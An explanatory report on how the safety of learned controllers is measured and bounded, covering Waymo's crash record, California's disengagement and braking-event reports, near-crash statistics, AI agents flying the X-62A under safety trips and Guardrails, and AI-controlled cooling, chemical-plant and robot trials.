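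Waymo's comparison is a plausible account of how well the car reacted. It doesn't show whether a careful driver, expecting children to appear, would already have been going more slowly beside a school at drop-off time and so needed to brake less hard. In the crash data, this is one minor injury in a category where Waymo has had about seven crashes, compared with the 93 expected from the benchmark.

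In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes of each other because their software made the same error in predicting how the truck would move. Waymo recalled its fleet in February 2024 to correct the fault.

### Criticism of the data

Hawkins reports in *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. Waymo has a fairly strong reply for injury crashes. Federal rules require it to report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury, and its cars record what happens around them, whereas many crashes between human drivers are never reported to the police. After outside researchers questioned its figures in 2024, Waymo also began counting injuries of unknown severity, which added a few crashes.

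The reply is weaker for behaviour that causes no crash. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, raised this objection to the IIHS study, and the school bus incidents support it. Waymo counts crashes in which another vehicle hits one of its cars stopped in the road. But if two other drivers collide while avoiding the stopped car and neither hits it, the comparison leaves the crash out. Police data treat human drivers the same way, so the crash rates are comparable, but neither rate measures how often a stopped robotaxi delays an ambulance.

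Critics also suggest that Waymo's cars injure fewer people because they sometimes drive empty. Waymo answers that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not its car has passengers. Airbag crashes are down as much as injury crashes, so empty seats can't explain most of the reduction.

Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have noted two further limits. Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, and catastrophic crashes are rare. These limits don't undermine the comparison on those roads, but they are reasons not to extend it to rural highways or to deaths.

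Waymo's remaining crashes increasingly reflect other people's driving. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or deployed an airbag, and found many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars were 91% less likely than human drivers to run into the vehicle ahead, but only 40% less likely to be hit from behind.

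This makes the total number of injury crashes a poor way to detect new faults. Suppose Waymo's cars cause a tenth of the injury crashes they are involved in, and an update doubles the number they cause. In a quarter that would otherwise have 28 injury crashes, the update would add about three, but chance often changes the count by five. Waymo could notice the change much sooner by counting only the crashes its cars caused, or by counting mistakes that did not end in a crash.

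## Which early measurements predict later crashes

Injury crashes are too rare, even in a fleet as large as Waymo's, to reveal a new fault quickly. Developers and regulators therefore also count early indicators, which are frequent events such as hard braking or a safety driver's takeover, and hope to estimate the rate of rarer accidents from them. Researchers have to test with data whether each indicator predicts crashes, because there is no formula for this like the one that linked shutdowns of one engine to failures of both engines.

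A useful early indicator has the same causes as the accident, and everyone counts it the same way. Once it becomes a target, a company should not be able to improve the count without improving safety. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar pair of tests from earlier research on distracted drivers. Near-crashes should have similar causes to crashes, and the frequencies of the two should be strongly correlated.

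### What California's disengagement reports counted

Until 2026, companies testing self-driving cars in California had to report disengagements, the occasions when control passed from the software to the safety driver. According to *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021), a disengagement counted if the technology failed or if the driver had to take control to operate the car safely. The annual reports gave the date, location and cause of each disengagement, along with each car's mileage.

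Whether a driver had to take over is a matter of judgement. The California DMV now says its old rule covered any deactivation, even routine and precautionary ones. Companies also described causes in their own words. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) found that some disengagements in crash reports were missing from the disengagement reports.

For 2018, Waymo reported 0.09 disengagements per 1,000 miles and Apple reported 871.65, according to Automotive Fleet. Apple's rate was nearly ten thousand times Waymo's, probably in part because the companies tested their cars and counted disengagements differently.

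Routes can also change disengagement rates a great deal. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that companies choose different vehicles, routes and test conditions. Suppose two companies use identical software that disengages every 10,000 miles on highways and every 1,000 miles in cities. If one does 90% of its driving on highways and the other does 90% in cities, the first will report a disengagement about every 5,300 miles and the second about every 1,100, which makes the second look almost five times worse.

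Caution can make a safer test look more dangerous. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt will report more disengagements but probably have fewer crashes. A driver who is looking at a phone, as Uber's was in Tempe, will rarely take over, which keeps the number of disengagements low.

Trends within one company are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that the rate may fall because drivers come to trust a car, even if its software hasn't changed. Waymo (2019) reported that its rate halved between 2017 and 2018 while its California mileage more than tripled. Better software is a likely explanation, but easier routes or more relaxed drivers would also have lowered the rate.

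### Did disengagements track crashes?

Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, collected California's disengagement and crash reports from September 2014 to November 2016. Their totals allow a rough comparison:

| Company | Miles | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 1,060,200 | 0.44 | 25 |
| Delphi | 19,751 | 29 | 1 |
| Volkswagen | 14,946 | 17 | 0 |
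| Cruise | 10,015 | 28 | 14 |
| Nissan | 5,584 | 24 | 1 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 2,412 | 564 | 0 |
| Bosch | 1,918 | 1,078 | 0 |

Waymo had the lowest disengagement rate and, among the companies with any crashes, the lowest crash rate, which fits the idea that disengagements predict crashes. But Cruise's cars crashed 28 times as often per mile as Delphi's, even though the two companies had almost the same disengagement rate. This gap is too large to be chance, though harder streets might explain much of it.

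Bosch's drivers took over about once a mile, and its cars had no crashes. But the cars covered so short a distance that, at Waymo's crash rate, they would have averaged only 0.05 crashes. Most of these companies drove too little for anyone to compare their crash rates.

*Autonomous Vehicles* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016) reports a strong correlation between the number of crashes and the number of autonomous miles. One would expect fleets with roughly similar crash rates to have more crashes when they drive more miles, so the correlation doesn't show whether a high disengagement rate predicts a high crash rate.

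Disengagements that accompany crashes also seem to have different causes from disengagements in general. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* examined 41 disengagements that accompanied crashes between 2015 and 2019. In 19 of them the operator had taken over as a precaution, and 16 were reactions to a reckless road user. None came from a fault in the car's perception, hardware or software. Banerjee and colleagues attribute 64% of all disengagements to the machine-learning system. Part of the difference comes from labelling, because Banerjee and colleagues put "recklessly behaving road user" under machine learning and design.

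Takeovers can be more informative if engineers replay each one in simulation to see whether the car would have crashed had the driver done nothing. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* reports that, in Waymo's simulations, about one in five driver-initiated takeovers would have ended in a collision. If that share applied to the lowest disengagement rate in 2019, 76 per million miles, drivers were preventing about 15 collisions per million miles. American drivers had an estimated 4.7 crashes per million miles in 2018. The comparison is rough, since the share may not apply to 2019 or to takeovers that the car requested, but it comes much closer to measuring danger than a count of takeovers does.

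### What replaced them in 2026

California DMV dropped disengagement reports because, it said, they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies had argued that many disengagements were routine or discretionary. They must now send the department four kinds of monthly report on their test vehicles:

- *System failures*, for cars with a safety driver. A company reports each time the driver took over because of a malfunction that kept the system from driving reliably.
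- *Immobilisations*, for driverless cars. The car has stopped in an active traffic lane and can't continue until somebody retrieves it or a person drives it, either at the scene or remotely.
- *Miles* driven by each car, with separate totals for testing with and without a driver.
- *Braking events*, which companies must also include when they apply for a driverless testing permit or want to widen its limits.

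The new reports solve some of the old problems. Companies must choose the cause of each system failure from a fixed list, and must report the failure even if a simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened. If a car becomes immobilised, they must also state whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks, details that crash rates don't include.

Someone at the company has to decide whether a driver took over because of a malfunction or out of caution. If the software confidently predicts the wrong path for a pedestrian and the driver brakes, the company might argue that nothing malfunctioned. Lin and colleagues note that the developer often has the most complete data and an interest in the result.

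The definition of a braking event leaves less room for judgement. California DMV counts braking by the automated system that meets all of these conditions:

- The car loses at least 3 metres per second of speed, or about 7 miles per hour.
- It slows at more than 5 metres per second per second, about half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second.
- It is driving itself on a public road where the speed limit is at least 35 miles per hour.

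The department first proposed a broader definition, but narrowed it so that harmless manoeuvres would not make the cars look dangerous. It also reasoned that unexpected braking is riskier on faster roads. However, the speed condition excludes most residential streets, so an emergency stop for a child on a 25-mile-per-hour street doesn't count.

Hard braking can also be a sign of good driving, such as when a child runs into the road. Companies must therefore report what the system identified as the reason for braking, including "no recognized object". That should help the department separate false alarms from real emergencies.

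A company can easily lower its count of hard-braking events in a way that makes its vehicles more dangerous. Uber's Tempe software held back hard braking, so a fleet running it would have had few such events. The immobilisation count has a similar weakness. In the Cruise crash, the safe action was to stay in the lane, which would probably have counted as an immobilisation. The department sets no limit on either count, so companies have less reason to manipulate them, but they know that the department sees the figures.

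Reporting began 120 days after the rules took effect, so there has been little time to compare the new indicators with crashes.

### Near-crashes and hard braking

A near-crash is an incident in which somebody avoids a collision by braking, steering or accelerating suddenly. Researchers find them by putting cameras and sensors in ordinary people's cars. The first large American study of this kind followed 100 cars for a year and about two million miles. *Analysis of factors affecting crash under risk scenarios* uses 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes from that study, or about 11 near-crashes per crash. *Crashing Left vs. Right* reports 1,465 crashes and 2,272 near-crashes from SHRP 2, a later and larger study, or only about 1.6 near-crashes per crash.

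The sevenfold difference between the two studies reflects how they counted crashes, not a decline in people's ability to avoid collisions. SHRP 2 counted any contact with an object as a crash, and even a single tyre leaving the road. Definitions of near-crashes also vary. *Dynamic road section risk identification model based on connected in-vehicle data* explains that researchers can get different counts from the same driving data by using different thresholds. One group counted a near-crash when a car slowed at 1.5 metres per second per second, less than a third of California's braking threshold, while also moving sharply sideways.

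Hard braking is easier to count because a phone or a car can detect it automatically. Li and colleagues, most of them at Google, compared hard braking recorded through Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 100,000 stretches of road in California and 65,000 in Virginia. After adjusting for road type, lanes, ramps and bends, they found that roads with more hard braking had higher crash rates in both states.

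The effect was much larger in Virginia than in California. The coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a road with twice as much hard braking had about 17% more crashes per mile in Virginia but only 1.4% more in California. *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk*, Arora and Li's (2026) summary for Google, calls the crash risk "significantly higher" on roads with more hard braking. That is true statistically, but the California difference is too small to be much use for comparing two roads.

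The study compares roads, not drivers or software. At one California freeway merge with more than 80 crashes in ten years, drivers braked hard over 70 times as often as on the average freeway in the state. The merge probably causes both the braking and the crashes. Hard-braking rates are therefore useful for deciding which junction to rebuild or which roads to leave out of an operating envelope, but the study doesn't show that a fleet that brakes hard more often than another will crash more often on the same roads.

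### Minor collisions and insurance claims

Minor collisions are closer to serious ones than hard braking is, since the car has already failed to avoid contact. They are also much more common than serious collisions. IIHS examined 736 crashes on public roads in which a self-driving system was engaged, and judged that people would probably have reported only 22% of them to the police. Human drivers leave few records of such minor bumps, so the other 78% have no good human benchmark. A company can still use these minor crashes to compare two versions of its own software.

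Waymo's record is one test of whether less serious crashes predict more serious ones. Over its first 7.1 million driverless miles, injury crashes were an estimated 80% to 85% below the human benchmark. By 271 million miles, serious-injury crashes were 95% below it. The early estimates correctly predicted a large reduction and, if anything, understated it. This is encouraging, but it comes from one company whose software changed over that period.

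Liability insurance claims are another possible indicator. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) credits Di Lillo and colleagues with introducing claims as a measure of safety, in work that led to the comparison of Waymo's claims over 25 million miles. The injured person files the claim, so the company can't decide what counts. Claims also tend to involve crashes that somebody blames on the fleet, so they are better than a total crash count for detecting software faults. However, claims can take months to arrive and settle, and people may be more willing to claim against a rich company than against another driver.

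### The claim of a fixed ratio

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, estimated that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. If such a ratio held everywhere, a company could calculate its number of major accidents from its number of minor ones, and halving the minor ones would also halve the major ones.

The driving data don't support a fixed ratio of disengagements or hard braking to crashes. Banerjee and colleagues found one crash for every 127 disengagements, and an earlier study described in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) found one for every 178. *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed* describes a study by Boggs and colleagues of 159,840 disengagements and 124 crashes, or one crash for every 1,289 disengagements. *Analyzing the Suitability of Vehicle Telematics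 Data as a Surrogate Safety Measure* reports that even for human drivers, the ratio of hard braking to crashes differs between rush hour, quieter periods and night.

The ratio of serious crashes to injury crashes may also differ between people and machines. In the human benchmark for Waymo's streets, about one injury crash in 18 involves a serious injury or death. For Waymo's cars, the figure is 3 in 183, or one in 61. If the human ratio applied to Waymo, the chance of three or fewer serious crashes would be less than 1%. But if Waymo's count missed the four serious crashes in the federal data, chance could reasonably explain the difference.

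A weaker but more plausible version of the claim is that removing a cause shared by minor and major accidents should reduce both. This fails when the causes differ. A chemical plant can prevent hundreds of slips on wet floors without making a runaway reaction any less likely. Likewise, an update that stops a robotaxi scraping kerbs would lower its collision count without helping it detect pedestrians it currently misses.

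### Estimating crashes from near-misses

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that hydrologists and insurers use to estimate how often events more extreme than any in their records will occur. Road safety researchers use it to estimate how often crashes occur. They measure how close each near-miss came to a collision, fit a curve to the closest ones, and extend the curve to the point of contact. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) says one advantage of the theory is that it doesn't assume a fixed ratio between near-misses and accidents.

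Time to collision, a common measure of closeness, is the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) treats a time of zero or less as a crash.

Suppose a fleet drives 100,000 miles and records 500 near-misses with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds. Half of them are below 1.35 seconds, a quarter are below 1.2 seconds, and the number keeps halving with each further 0.15-second drop. Reaching zero takes ten halvings, so about one near-miss in 1,024 should be a crash. The expected number of crashes is therefore 0.49 in 100,000 miles, or 4.9 per million miles.

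Real near-misses may not thin out at a constant pace, so researchers usually fit a more flexible curve, the generalised Pareto distribution. The chance that a near-miss is at least x seconds closer than the threshold is then

(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

σ sets how quickly near-misses become rarer as contact approaches, and ξ sets whether this decline slows down (ξ > 0) or speeds up (ξ < 0). At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−x/σ), which gives the constant halving in the example when σ is about 0.22 seconds.

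The estimate is very sensitive to ξ. If the average near-miss is as close as before, a ξ of 0.1 raises the estimate from 4.9 to 17 crashes per million miles, and a ξ of −0.1 lowers it to 0.24. With 500 near-misses, the 95% margin of error on ξ is about 0.09 either way, so most of that range remains plausible. Under the zero-failure bound, driving the 100,000 miles without a crash would rule out rates above 30 per million. The near-misses therefore only roughly halve the upper limit, but they also give a central estimate, which a crash-free record can't.

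The method assumes that the curve continues smoothly from near-misses to crashes, and that later traffic resembles the recorded traffic. Smoothness is a reasonable assumption for a car that sometimes brakes a little late, because it will have many close calls and occasionally a collision. The assumption is doubtful for a car whose learned policy sometimes fails to detect a cyclist at all. That car may have no unusual near-misses with the cyclists it detects, so the curve would not predict collisions with cyclists it does not detect.

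Tests of the method have had mixed results. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* cites studies in which the method predicted crash counts more accurately than regression did. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) applied it to sensor data from Waymo's cars and overestimated the number of the most severe near-misses. The data included no recorded crashes, so the crash estimates couldn't be checked. Waymo has now had enough crashes for a better test, in which researchers would fit the curve to one year's near-misses and compare its prediction with the next year's crashes.

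## Learned controllers in a fighter jet and in industrial plants

In 2022, learned policies took control of two valves at the Yokkaichi chemical plant and, in December, of a full-sized fighter jet. Both the plant and the Air Force relied on a safety layer around the controller and on people ready to take over. Neither had an operating record comparable to Waymo's millions of driverless miles to show how rarely its controller failed.

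### Bringing agents from simulation to the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight software. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, chose it for a programme on dogfighting (close-range combat between aircraft). The programme's AI agents taught themselves in "billions" of simulations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. At first the simulations had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure, so an agent could win with a manoeuvre that might have broken a real jet. The developers added those rules before the first flight.

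Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes the company's tests of an agent that first flew in detailed simulations, then ran on real aircraft hardware, and only then flew under supervision. To be ready for flight, the agent had to win more than 90% of its fights when attacking and lose fewer than 10% when defending. These criteria are clear, but they mostly measure fighting skill. A separate goal was that the agent almost never break safety rules, such as staying above 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft.

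DARPA had planned to fly the agents on small-scale aircraft first. It skipped that stage because the X-62A was available, which saved a year or more, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Between 1 and 16 December 2022, agents from DARPA and from an Air Force programme flew 12 tests against simulated opponents, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. DARPA found no major problems, but the agents did not fly exactly as they had in simulation.

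DARPA's programme had made 21 flights by September 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). That month, the X-62A flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine says all 21 flights came before these dogfights. The X-62A started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and finally flew nose to nose with the F-16, coming within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI agent but never had to during the dogfights, according to Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024).

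During the flights, pilots noticed that Shield AI's agent closed in too aggressively before firing its simulated gun. They suggested a rule that tied its closing speed to its distance from the target, and the engineers built the rule into the agent's training.

The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. The changes affected the agents, the control laws and other software on the aircraft, according to Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that coordinated them. In the Air Force programme, engineers could update an agent with data from one flight and fly it again within hours.

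The agents that fought the human pilot therefore had very short records of their own. Even if nobody had changed the software, 21 flights without a serious failure would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 13% of flights.

### The limits on the agents' commands

The X-62A's system of "safety trips", which dates from the late 1990s, did not change. The Air Current reports that it monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disengages the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) explains that the limits are tighter than those of an ordinary F-16, which leaves the pilot room to recover. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, said every test was "low risk", meaning no riskier than flying an F-16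 normally.

The statement that pilots never had to disengage the agent in the dogfights doesn't cover automatic disengagements by the safety trips. The number of trips per flight hour would be a useful early indicator, because it would show how often an agent came close to a limit.

A safety trip ends the test run, which is a nuisance when engineers want to study flight near a limit. In September 2024 the school tested a gentler safety layer called Guardrails on the X-62A. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe how it repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre now. The manoeuvre in these tests was a level 180-degree turn. If the predicted path stays well within the limits, the pilot's command passes through unchanged. As the margin shrinks, Guardrails mixes in more of the backup command:

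command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

Here λ rises from 0, when the pilot has full control, to 1, when the backup manoeuvre has replaced the pilot's command. At 450 miles per hour and a 60-degree bank, a level turn has a radius of about 1.5 miles. An aircraft flying straight at a boundary must therefore start turning at least that far from it.

A human pilot flew all these tests and deliberately tried to break the limits. Guardrails completed all 14 test points over five flights and kept the aircraft within its altitude limits and out of the restricted airspace. It also had some faults:

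- The aircraft exceeded its limits on acceleration by fractions of a g, because Guardrails used a simplified model of how the jet responds to commands.
- When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down.
- In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and none of the limits covered speed.

Having a pilot try to break the limits is a good way to find faults, but a learned policy may issue commands that a pilot would not think of. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes simulations of the X-62A in which a related safety layer kept a learned policy within its limits, after the researchers had tuned it.

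### More tasks, but still a pilot on board

In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall sat in the front seat of the X-62A while agents flew it through parts of a dogfight. Neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls, according to Air Force Reserve Command.

In autumn 2025, a project called Have Remy tested agents on dodging simulated missiles. Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents, and the best moved up through increasingly realistic simulators, Aerospace America reports. At least five flew, over about six flights. To turn left, one agent unexpectedly banked right and pushed the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats. The 0.2 g lower limit in the Guardrails tests would have blocked that manoeuvre. As in the earlier flights, engineers could develop and test updates in hours, according to The Aviationist (2026).

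*X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in April 2026 agents used a live infrared sensor to intercept other aircraft 27 times in eight flights. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler) describes a parallel project that tested stronger safety rules to keep agents within limits set by the user. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent had flown a standard F-16 fitted with a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control.

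The Air Force has thus widened what the agents may do without removing their supervisors. This is cautious, but it means none of these flights tested what happens when an agent fails with nobody on board.

### Cooling Google's data centres

Google began with an AI system that only gave advice. Some of its neural networks predicted how different settings of pumps, chillers and other cooling equipment would affect energy use. Others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that the recommended settings would not break operating limits. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported in 2016 that the system cut the energy used for cooling by 40% in a live test.

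Staff checked the recommendations and carried them out by hand, but found that this took too much effort. By 2018 the system was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe how it issues a set of commands every five minutes:

1. The system reads thousands of sensors and predicts the effects of possible actions.
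2. It discards actions when it has low confidence in its predictions, and checks the rest against limits set by the data centre's operators.
3. It sends the best remaining action to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against a separate set of limits before carrying it out.

If the AI system breaks a safety limit, control automatically passes to a neutral state. Staff can also switch the AI off at any time, which returns the cooling to conventional rules. Google restricted the range of settings the AI could use, which reduced the savings, and planned to widen the range later.

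Gamble and Gao report that the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to about 30% over the first nine months of direct control. The 30% is relative to past performance, while the 40% for the earlier advice came from a test that switched the recommendations on and off, so the two figures don't show that direct control saved less energy. A comparison with the past is weaker evidence because the weather or the equipment may also have changed.

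### Three-month trials in commercial buildings

A later experiment compared a learned policy with conventional control under much more similar conditions. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a learned cooling policy at a university and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to improve a score, in this case for low energy use. Each test lasted three months, and the learned policy and the conventional controller alternated daily. The researchers compared hours with similar temperatures and cooling demand, leaving out the first two hours after each change of controller.

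The learned policy used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the other building. Both controllers sometimes broke the limits on readings such as temperature, partly because some limits were too tight, and they did so at similar rates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats these results as two field experiments, not as proof of a lasting rollout.

Because the controllers alternated, the learned policy controlled each site for only about six weeks. It also retrained every day on all the data so far, so each version ran for at most a day. Replacing the controller that often would be reckless in a driverless car, but in these buildings a poor decision would mostly waste energy or make people uncomfortable, and the building's own system checked every command.

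The hardest part was writing down the limits, because building managers could judge whether a given situation was acceptable but struggled to list every unacceptable one in advance. Luo and colleagues set 59 limits on commands and 24 on sensor readings, and the limits on commands sometimes conflicted so badly that they allowed no action.

Luo and colleagues also found a fault that could not be detected from an ordinary accuracy score. The conventional controller had rarely varied its settings, so a network trained on that controller's records could predict energy use well without accounting for the effect of its own actions, which would make it useless for choosing them. To detect this, the researchers changed one setting at a time and compared the predicted effect with what cooling experts expected.

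### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

The Yokkaichi plant belonged to the Japanese company JSR when the project began in August 2020, and later became part of ENEOS Materials. Its distillation column separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at similar temperatures. Sudden weather changes disrupted the process in ways that conventional automatic control could not handle, so operators set two important valves by hand.

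Yokogawa (2022) describes how the learned policy came to control those valves. Engineers built a simulator from the plant's design data and trained the policy in it. They then checked its proposed actions against live data and past records, including records from periods when something had gone wrong. At first, operators entered the policy's instructions by hand, and experienced operators had to be satisfied with them. Before giving the policy control of the valves, the companies also planned what to do if the AI malfunctioned.

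From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the policy ran the column for 840 hours. The products met their specifications, and the operators had little to do except monitor it. Under the zero-failure bound, 840 hours without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about one every 12 days. This is weak evidence of safety against any serious hazard, so the plant still depended on its existing interlocks to prevent accidents.

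After a maintenance shutdown, the trial resumed and ran until the plant formally adopted the policy in March 2023. The longer trial exposed the policy to both summer and winter, with outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C. More hours of operation in January could not have covered that range. Yokogawa reports no problems over the year and 40% less steam use than under manual control.

Yokogawa's accounts differ on whether a single controller ran for the whole year. Its 2023 announcement says the same model could stay in use after the shutdown, but a later customer story says a more stable version started in April 2022. If the customer story is right, an earlier version ran for the 35 days. Plant staff have since worked on another version and say they can go straight back to the current one if the new one fails.

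### How a safety layer changes the evidence needed

Without a safety layer, the plant owner in the earlier example needed 300,000 failure-free hours to show that dangerous failures happen no more than once in 100,000 hours. A safety layer divides this task into two easier ones. If the agent issues dangerous commands at a rate of d per hour, and the layer fails to stop a fraction p of them, dangerous failures happen at a rate of

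d × p

If the agent issues a dangerous command at most once in 100 hours, and the layer misses at most one in 1,000 of those commands, together they allow at most one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. To have 95% confidence in both figures together, the owner would need about 370 hours without a dangerous command and 3,700 tests of the layer without a miss. A single unit could complete the 370 hours in 15 days instead of running for 34 years. Engineers could run the 3,700 tests by feeding dangerous commands to the layer, without waiting for the agent to produce them.

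The calculation also helps explain how the X-62A's engineers could change the agents so often. An owner who replaces the agent but not the layer has to repeat the 370 hours but can keep the layer's test results. Those results remain valid only if the new agent's dangerous commands resemble the ones in the tests.

An agent that learns to save energy could start issuing dangerous commands more often, because the most efficient settings may lie close to the safety limits. If it issued one every hour instead of every 100 hours, dangerous failures would become a hundred times more frequent, even if the layer that blocks such commands were as reliable as before. Plants should therefore record every command the layer blocks and treat a rise in the number as a reason for demotion.

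### When a safety layer does not help

A safety layer can be wrong about the state of the system it protects. Luo and colleagues found that temperature sensors drifted over time. If the agent and the safety layer rely on the same faulty sensor, the agent may issue a dangerous command and the layer may approve it. The two failures are then not independent, so the multiplication above gives far too low a rate. Separate sensors would help. Wider margins for errors in the layer's model would also help, but they would further restrict what the agent can do.

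Some hazards lie within the permitted range. The rapid loss of speed in the Guardrails tests broke no limit because nobody had set one for it. Other harms build up slowly, so each command can pass a check on its own even when the commands together cause harm. In the commercial buildings, some choices affected the cooling plant for weeks, and the researchers kept one of them, the order in which the chillers switch on, out of the agent's control. More testing of the layer against its written limits would not reveal a missing one. Engineers would have to run the whole system and look for bad outcomes of any kind, so these hazards still need a longer probation.

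The layer also needs a safe state to put the system in. A building can return to its conventional controller within minutes, though it will use some extra energy. Even a car's fallback can do harm, as in the Cruise crash in San Francisco, where the car dragged the pedestrian while pulling over. An aircraft can't stop, and a level turn is safe at 20,000 feet in empty airspace but not in a narrow valley. In a real fight, breaking off to stabilise the aircraft could get it shot down. Kendall said that a person who tries to intervene in such a fight will lose, according to DefenseScoop. DARPA wants its F-16 tests to lead to teams of uncrewed aircraft, which will have no safety pilot to take over after the layer trips. The flights so far are therefore much better evidence for continuing to test with a pilot on board than for flying without one.

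If the AI at Yokkaichi stops, operators may have to set the two valves by hand again, because conventional automatic control never handled them well. The plant could keep operators in practice by regularly switching the AI off for a shift.

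## Field trials of robots run by AI

Robots that pick up and move objects fail much more often than the controllers at Yokkaichi and in the X-62A did. When they fail, they usually drop something or get stuck, which does little harm, so companies can let the failures happen and count them.

Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, ran two of the trials compared here. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes the company's work at a BMW factory, and Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026) covers its tests in homes. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes a warehouse robot at Amazon, and *Habilis-β* (2026) covers a humanoid that Tommoro Robotics tested on a logistics task.

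| Trial | Amount of operation | Result | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure's humanoids loading sheet metal at BMW | About 1,250 hours | More than 90,000 parts loaded | Goal of no interventions; no count published |
| Amazon's robot putting goods on fabric shelves | 100,000 attempts | 85.9% successful | One person checks items and feeds three robots |
| Figure's humanoids doing chores in 30 homes | 420 attempts | 56% successful | Any safety intervention counted as a failure |
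| A humanoid running Tommoro's policy, repeating a logistics task | One-hour runs | 82.7% successful | About every 137 seconds |

In every case, the results come from the company that developed the robot or the policy controlling it.

### Humanoids on a car assembly line

Figure's robots took sheet-metal parts from racks at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and placed them on a welding fixture. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that two robots took part. Figure says the deployment lasted 11 months and BMW Group says ten, but 1,250 hours of operation would fill only 125 ten-hour shifts, or about six months of weekdays if one robot worked at a time.

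Figure set two reliability targets. The robot had to place all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles, and it had to work each shift without anyone pausing or resetting it. Figure doesn't say whether the robot met either target. At three parts per cycle, the robots completed about 30,000 cycles, so even 99% accuracy would have meant about 300 faulty cycles. The company reports "minimal hardware failures", most often in the forearm, but gives no number. Neither company says whether remote operators helped.

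Even if nobody had intervened in 1,250 hours, the true rate could be as high as one intervention every 417 hours under the zero-failure bound. That would be good enough for loading metal, where a person can reset the robot, but it is little evidence of how often robots would injure people. BMW concludes that humanoids can do such work safely, but Salvador notes that the plant had added safety barriers and partitions, so people probably rarely walked into a robot's path during those hours.

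BMW introduces such robots in stages. It assesses a robot on paper, tries it on real factory tasks in the manufacturer's laboratory, runs a short test in a plant, and then starts a pilot. A wheeled humanoid from Hexagon had its first test at the Leipzig plant in December 2025, with another planned for April 2026 and a pilot for that summer. BMW says it has defined criteria for evaluating suppliers, but it doesn't list them. The next job at Spartanburg, putting parts in order for the assembly line, will go to Figure's newer robot, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW*.

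### A hundred thousand attempts in a warehouse

Amazon's trial gives much better evidence about failures, because human observers labelled the outcome of every attempt. The robot pushes aside the goods already in a fabric bin and inserts another item. It uses learned models to judge how much space it can make, and it chooses from a set of motions designed by engineers.

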